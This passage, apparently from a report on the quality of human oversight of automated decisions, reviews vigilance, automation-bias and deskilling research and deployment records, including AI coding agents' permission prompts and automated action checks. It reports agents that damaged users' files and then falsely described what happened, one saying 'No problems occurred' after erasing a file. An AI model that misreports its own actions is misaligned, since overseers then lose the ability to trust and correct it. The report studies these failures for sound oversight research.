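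These beliefs strongly predicted delegation. In a model that included both belief and self-confidence, the odds of delegating were about 47% higher when people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 20 points higher, and about 27% lower when their confidence in their own ability was 20 points higher. This suggests that complex problems could lead people to delegate by making them less sure of themselves. But in Fügener and colleagues' experiments, people's certainty was a poor guide on the hardest cases.

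The participants learned the correct answer after every round, which few supervisors do. Without that information, mistaken beliefs could last much longer.

### How far taking advice resembles delegation

Biswas and colleagues distinguish delegation from consultation, in which people ask an AI for information or suggestions but make the final decision themselves. The experiments in this section range from consultation to delegation.

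| Experiment | What people could hand over | Did they see the machine's answer first? |
|---|---|---|
| Bogert and colleagues | Part of an estimate | Yes |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Part of a forecast | Yes |
| Chiatti and colleagues | A future task, in theory | Only for a similar task |
| Fügener and colleagues | The label for one photograph | No |
| Biswas and colleagues | One answer | No |

People who fully adopt an algorithm's estimate end up with the same number as people who delegate, but they have first made their own estimate and compared the two. If the algorithm estimates 5,000 people in a photograph that shows about 50, they can notice the error, whereas people who hand over the photograph without seeing the AI's answer cannot. Supervision coverage is complete in the first case and zero in the second. Difficulty could easily affect the two choices differently, because delegating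 also saves the effort of making an estimate, which people in the advice experiments had to make anyway.

Bogert and colleagues also excluded 14 participants from the analysis of their first experiment who had either adopted the advice every time or ignored it every time. Those who always adopted it were some of the most relevant participants, because they came closest to full delegation.

Even Fügener and colleagues' participants, who handed over the whole answer, decided separately for each photograph whether to delegate. An organisation often makes that decision only once. When the benefits agency installs software to check 40,000 claims a month, no clerk decides whether to delegate each claim, so nobody has to consider whether a particular claim is too hard for the software.

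## Experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors

People miss more errors the longer they watch, the more steadily a machine behaves and the rarer its errors are. They also tend to follow a machine's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In most of the experiments behind these findings, anyone who looked at the right dial could recognise the error, so the experiments are better evidence about repetitive decisions than about complex ones.

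### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory test he designed. For two hours, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

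The idea of a vigilance decrement comes from results Mackworth published in 1948. People's detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on the work of tank crews. Many later experiments confirmed the decline. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

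In Mackworth's test, the loss in detection was modest, and most of it happened before Bainbridge's half-hour limit. With a similar loss, a reviewer at the benefits agency who recognised 60% of errors at the start of the day would still recognise at least half of all errors later. That is far more than in Turan's model of approval fatigue, where the simulated reviewer's detection rate falls to 20%.

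Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or even eliminate the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, points out that urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines in a tired reviewer. The reviewer may become worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones, become more reluctant to report doubtful cases, or simply stop looking for a while. In 1995 See and colleagues combined results from 138 experimental conditions and concluded that people often get worse at telling signals from everything else. Thomson and colleagues later objected that growing reluctance could be mistaken for this loss of ability. If people hardly ever raise false alarms to begin with, becoming more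 reluctant can only reduce their correct reports.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words and respond whenever one named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. Counting only responses to these words and the real targets, people became more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review also point to reluctance and lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate accept that researchers have sometimes measured a loss of ability that was not there, but think it goes too far to say that ability never declines.

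An office could respond to reluctance by making doubtful cases easy to report, whereas lapses in attention call for breaks. Some of the reluctance may be reasonable. An analysis of 30 experiments suggested that people at first overestimate how common signals are, then adjust until they report about as many as there are.

Making a monitoring task more complex has had inconsistent effects on how well people perform. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout.

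### Steady machines

Mackworth's volunteers had to find every signal themselves. A supervisor more often watches a machine that handles most problems, and has to catch the ones it misses. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. For some, the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout four half-hour sessions. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one.

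A year earlier, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported an experiment of the same kind with 24 people. The system caught either 9 or 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. For some people this number stayed the same, and for others it changed. When the system missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved. After 40 minutes, people with the changeable system were catching more than 80% of its failures, while those with the steady system still caught few. The researchers turned the system off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used the steady system then improved, but did not catch up with the others.

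People watched a system that always caught 9 out of 16 malfunctions no more closely than one that always caught 14. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from the system's consistency rather than its reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an opinion of a machine early on and stop revising it if nothing changes. But each of these two groups had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

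In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to watch the system caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. People became complacent only when they had other tasks as well. A clerk who only reviews claims may therefore be better able to catch errors than a software developer who approves an AI agent's requests while working on something else. But the clerk will see errors far less often than people in the 1992 experiment, who had to catch at least two every ten minutes.

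Professionals have the same problem. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air-traffic controllers a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed, considerably fewer of them spotted a conflict than when they worked without it.

### Wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared people working with and without a machine's advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced each event and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were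 always right.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students missed 41% of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with only 3% of those events without it. They also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Yet they did better overall with the aid, because it helped them with many of the other 88 events. If the gains and losses per event stayed the same, the aid would have to be wrong about more than 20% of events to do more harm than good, though people would probably trust such a poor aid less.

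The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, but knowing that a machine can fail was not enough to make people check it.

Professional pilots made similar errors in another simulation, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, they said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

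Later experiments suggest that people follow wrong advice for several reasons. Some do not check the other information, some check it and dismiss it, and some look at it without taking it in. Requiring clerks to open the relevant file would help only the first group.

A second person does not necessarily help. In a further experiment by Skitka, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the individuals. A prompt to verify each instruction made no difference. When the researchers explained in advance how people over-rely on such aids, students followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six instead of 3.8, but still missed as many unannounced events.

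### Rare errors

In most vigilance experiments, the signal disappears within moments, whereas a claim file, a mammogram or an X-ray of a suitcase stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction. Experiments with brief signals therefore leave open whether people also miss rare items when they can look for as long as they like.

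People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial images of luggage for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when 50% of the bags contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this result and similar ones from simpler searches, such as looking for a T among Ls.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many misses occur because people never look at the part of the image that contains the target. At the agency, a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for days may similarly close a file after reading the first page.

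Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read just these 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, and missed about 12% of the cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

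The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only one improved detection. It interrupted the normal work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

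These results complicate the formula for the supervision gap, which treats the detection rate as fixed. If the error rate of the agency's software falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, each reviewer who picks files at random will see a wrong decision about once every five or six days. Reviewers will then see fewer errors and will probably recognise a smaller share of those they see. Choosing files by risk score might make reviewers better at spotting errors in the files they read, because more of those files contain errors. In the earlier example, one in 30 of the chosen files contained an error, compared with one in 200 of all files.

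### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

None of this explains why people miss fairly common errors in a short session. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

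| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. An office that measures its staff's accuracy while the software is working well could therefore fail to notice which of them can work without it.

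Experience may help people judge a doubtful image, but it does not make them check their instruments. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had failed to announce.

### Dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how well people supervise AI agents through permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

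Testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic compared their decisions with those of the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a program, rather than the user, reviews each of the agent's actions. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
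|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the person and the check had to approve every command, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the check alone. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the check also caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Some commands may have been harder for both to detect as dangerous. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

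People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same person over time. Unless the command's timing was random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest.

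Showing each tester a single dangerous command had advantages too. It kept the danger rare, as it is in ordinary work, and nobody could learn from an earlier example what to look for. With 1,053 independent answers, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall figure of 13.6% by more than about two percentage points. Hiding the study's purpose was also sensible, because people look harder when they know they are looking for dangerous commands.

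The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention in isolated environments. Higher stakes might help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards for different targets were unequal, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward. But users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, so the testers may not have been unusually careless.

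Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers. It had designed the check to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If most of the planted commands were of these kinds, the test favored the check, which might do worse against less obvious dangers.

The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate for the check. A program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions in a session and the check wrongly blocks 1% of them, it interrupts the work twice. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, has at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. This suggests that blocks are fairly infrequent there, but it doesn't show how many are mistakes. A false-alarm rate for the testers would also help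 to show whether people in long sessions had become worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to refuse anything.

Even so, people who took three times as much care with their own code would block only about 41% of the dangerous commands. The study's weaknesses make the size of the difference uncertain, but they are unlikely to reverse it unless the check also blocks a lot of harmless work.

### Failures of attention and failures of understanding

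A reviewer can miss an error by not looking properly, which is the main problem with repetitive work, or by looking and not recognising it, which is the main problem with complex work. The experiments tested one of these failures much more than the other.

| Experiment | Could people recognise the error if they looked? | What it mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth | Usually | Attention over a long watch |
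| Parasuraman and colleagues | Yes | Attention divided between tasks |
| Skitka | Yes | Attention, and deference to advice |
| Evans and colleagues | Often, but some cancers are hard to see | Attention to rare targets |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Depended on experience | Understanding, and deference to advice |
| Anthropic | Depended on knowledge of commands | Attention and understanding together |

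In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid noticed 97% of the events that it failed to announce, so they understood the gauges. The students with the aid had the same gauges but failed to use them. Evans and colleagues similarly showed radiologists the same cancers twice. The radiologists missed 12% when cancer was common, probably because those cancers were difficult to recognise. The share rose to 30% in ordinary work because they saw cancer so rarely.

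Anthropic's figures do not separate the causes so cleanly, but they limit how much tiredness can explain. If the testers had blocked 17% of commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. The decline over the session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved. In the other cases, they may have been approving by habit from the start, or they may have read the command without realising what it would do. For example, `git reset --hard` can discard unsaved changes to a project, but someone who has never used it could not tell that from the name. Asking the testers afterwards what the planted command would have done might have separated these two explanations.

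None of these experiments asked people to check a machine's answer to a problem they could not have solved themselves, such as planning the agency's routes. The closest evidence is Franco and colleagues' experiment with route questions, but its participants were not supervising a machine and had no proposed route to inspect.

Remedies for inattention may not help people catch errors in complex decisions. A break may help a clerk concentrate on income checks, but even a rested clerk cannot tell by looking whether a route through 20 addresses is the shortest.

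### Whether a human reviewer improves the result

A reviewer can catch many of a machine's errors and still add almost nothing if they also spoil some of its correct decisions. In Skitka's experiment, the aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, and students who used it averaged 88.7 correct responses, less than one more than the aid alone. They responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events that it got wrong, but failed on about five of the 88 that it got right. In most of those five, they overlooked an announcement or responded wrongly, since they also had to steer.

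*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments covering many tasks. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and the results were more promising for tasks that involved creating content.

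People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for supervising delegated decisions, because organisations often delegate a decision because they think the machine makes it better. A person who is worse at the task overall can still help by knowing which cases to overrule, but Fügener and colleagues found that people are poor judges of their own accuracy on hard cases.

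Doing better together than either the person or the machine does alone is a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy and distinguish it from two more modest aims of oversight: taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. A person who takes over when the benefits agency's software crashes is useful even if the software is more accurate whenever it works. Experiments that compare average accuracy on ordinary cases do not measure that benefit.

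Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a reviewer at the agency restores five payments that the software wrongly stopped and five that it was right to stop. The number of correct decisions does not change. But if each wrongly stopped payment would have cost a family its rent, and each payment restored by mistake costs the agency £50 that it can later recover, the reviewer has prevented serious harm at little cost.

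## Records of how deployed systems are supervised

Records from working systems show that people often let a machine's decisions through with little or no checking, although some staff do correct its errors. Unlike most experiments, these records cover ordinary work with real consequences. But they usually include approvals, refusals and review times rather than errors, so they seldom show whether someone had good reason to let a decision through.

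### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents leave the most detailed records because the software logs every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, each a single action such as running code or sending a message. Claude judged from the surrounding text how complex the task was and whether a person took part. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

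This is some of the most direct evidence that people supervise complex work less. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If the number of steps is the main reason, people supervise both complex and repetitive tasks less because they require too many approvals.

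The true shares of actions with human involvement may be lower, because when Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but rarely made the opposite mistake. But customers may review the finished work in systems that Anthropic cannot see. Most of the actions had low stakes. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

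Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

These figures could mean that people supervise an agent less as they get used to it, since a user who turns on automatic approval no longer has to look at each action before it happens. Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but do it by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

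The interruptions give this second explanation only modest support. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. Automatic approval itself also makes interruptions more likely, because users no longer get prompts where they could refuse an action. Interrupting works only for errors that take time to do harm, and an agent can delete a folder before anyone has read the command.

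The experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been more willing to automate approvals from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day.

Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To tell whether supervision had got worse, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions the agents attempted and how often people stopped them in time.

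Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent is unsure where it is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently.

### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users are therefore willing to refuse an agent, but the difference is only weak evidence that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject it because they have thought of something better.

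Many actions never lead to a prompt. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without one. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate leaves out everything that users had approved in advance, so it is a poor measure of how much of an agent's work people look at.

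### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode's automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

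This result fits the study of 1,053 testers, in which the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But users in the comparison of flagged sessions chose their own mode rather than being assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different tasks or written clearer instructions. Many of those who chose manual approval may have had rules that let commands through without a prompt, so some of the harm in their sessions may have come from commands that nobody approved.

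The percentages also leave out every session that the safety systems did not flag. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode. The systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, of which 72 do. The shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found, but auto mode has slightly more flagged sessions with serious harm. An experiment would assign sessions to the two modes at random and count the serious harm in all of them, including those not flagged.

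Unlike the study of testers, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate, though for an earlier version of the check. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with the check. Few users seem to be that careful, so an average would not show any harm to them.

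Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Most blocks don't interrupt the user because the agent finds another way to proceed, and only about 7% of chats include an interruption. With checks like this, users see very few of the agent's attempted errors, and the quality of supervision depends mainly on the automated reviewer.

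### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 were cases of confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrations of an attack and 83 were weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

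Gaps in user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not give the user enough information, and a few reports involved both. More careful reading would not have prevented all of these cases. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file, which could be harmful.

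Among the cases of harm and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 83% of users noticed the damage immediately, but 40% of the damage was permanent. People often recognised the error but could not stop or undo it in time. In 68% of the cases where the agents' reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% they falsely described the events. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

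These shares describe the reports, not agents in general. People are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, which probably makes permanent damage look more common than it is. They also cannot report damage they have not noticed, so the true share noticed immediately is probably below 83%. The number of uneventful sessions for each report is unknown.

### Claims rejected in 1.2 seconds

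Laws in many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined internal records of how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Cigna's PXDX system checks each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna covers it. When the patient's illness isn't on the list, the claim goes to a doctor for rejection.

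Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

On paper, every rejection was supervised, because a doctor signed it. But former employees said the doctors did not see any patient records. If so, they could not have recognised a wrong rejection, however long they spent on it. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said it had created the system to speed up payments, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was denied care.

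The decision Cigna automated was simple, since anyone could look up an illness on a list. Its main reason for using software seems to have been cost. Former executives said that rejecting a claim by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without opening the file. It expected that adding the test to the list would let it reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim.

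For this test, PXDX replaced automatic payment, not careful review, with automatic rejection for some illnesses. As a result, patients rather than the insurer paid for unreviewed errors. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. Unless patients with wrongly rejected claims appealed more often than others, about 95% of the wrong rejections would stand.

The records are strong evidence that the doctors were not supervising the software, but they do not show how large the supervision gap was or how many of the 300,000 rejections were wrong. If the list was accurate, most of the rejections may have been correct under patients' insurance policies.

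### How often officials overrule an algorithm

Many organisations record how often staff change a machine's decision, known as the override rate. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. Officers enter her answers to a questionnaire, and the software rates the risk on five levels, from none to extreme. The level determines what protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that the decision is "being left to an algorithm".

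The 95% does not prove that conclusion, though it may be right, because officers would also keep most ratings if most ratings were good. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Spain has become dependent on VioGén, but the system has also reduced repeat attacks overall. Officers can only raise a rating, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, so the 95% includes any ratings they thought were too high. The figure also predates a major overhaul of the system that the Spanish government announced in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

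The problem applies to any override rate. Suppose three benefits offices each use software to make 10,000 decisions, and reviewers in each office overturn 100 of them, or 1%.

| Office | Wrong decisions by the software | Wrong decisions overturned | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

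Office A has good software and excellent reviewers. Office B's reviewers miss 90% of the errors. Office C's reviewers are no better than chance at choosing which decisions to overturn, and they do more harm than good. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the three offices apart. A high rate is no more informative, because it could mean the software is bad or the reviewers overrule it when they shouldn't.

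To distinguish the offices, the manager could have an independent reviewer decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided. In a sample of 500, this reviewer should find no uncorrected errors in office A, about 45 in B and about 50 in C. Rechecking each office's 100 overturned decisions would separate B from C, because 90 of C's would prove to have been correct originally.

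Estimating how many errors reviewers miss takes a larger sample when errors are rarer. If only 0.5% of decisions are wrong, 500 cases will contain two or three errors, which is too few. The office could instead plant cases with known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, as long as it corrected the errors before they affected anyone. Records of how long reviewers spend on each case and which files they open are easier to collect. They can show that nobody could have checked a decision, as at Cigna, but they don't measure how well reviewers checked the other decisions.

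These methods are of little use for decisions with no agreed standard. An independent check of a route would have to come from other software or a calculated limit.

### Child-welfare workers who corrected wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether staff overrule a machine when it is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will later be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

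The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some records, often as zero, and had shown workers some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done up to the end of 2017.

Workers declined to investigate 34% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, a much higher override rate than in Spain. They declined 43% of the cases that were wrongly labelled, but still investigated the other 57%.

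Workers responded more strongly when the tool understated the risk. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the investigated cases, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose risk had been understated, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

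After the tool's introduction, staff investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. They still investigated about 45% of all calls, so they had shifted their attention towards cases with higher scores.

The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. They had listened to the call and could look up the family's records themselves, and this information would often have pointed towards the correct score. For supervision, having evidence that did not pass through the faulty software mattered more than whether they spotted the fault or just gave more weight to what they had heard. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors had no such evidence.

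The study has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as correct, but it is only a forecast. Many of the displayed scores were close to it, so some mandatory labels counted as wrong may have been off by one point. The workers also overruled scores that were too high less consistently than scores that were too low. Since the researchers could not vary the working conditions, they could not tell whether the workers' access to records, their time or their experience made the difference.

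### Whether people keep the skill to check

All the hotline workers De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might not do as well, and even experienced people might lose skills they no longer need every day. The best records on skill loss come from medicine, because doctors sometimes use AI one day and work without it the next.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before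 its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they had already learned to work without AI.

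But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustments missed. The decline was also largest at the clinic with the highest initial rate, where some of it may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

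The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the same three months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced, although earlier trials suggest that AI usually raises the rate by about eight points. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. The doctors may also have looked less carefully in all examinations once they had AI to rely on. A comparison with similar clinics that did not introduce AI during those months could have helped separate these explanations.

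Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), asked whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. Changed habits would do the same harm to patients on days without AI, but might be much easier to reverse.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

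| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors clearly did better while they had the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after the period with AI differed reliably from its results before it.

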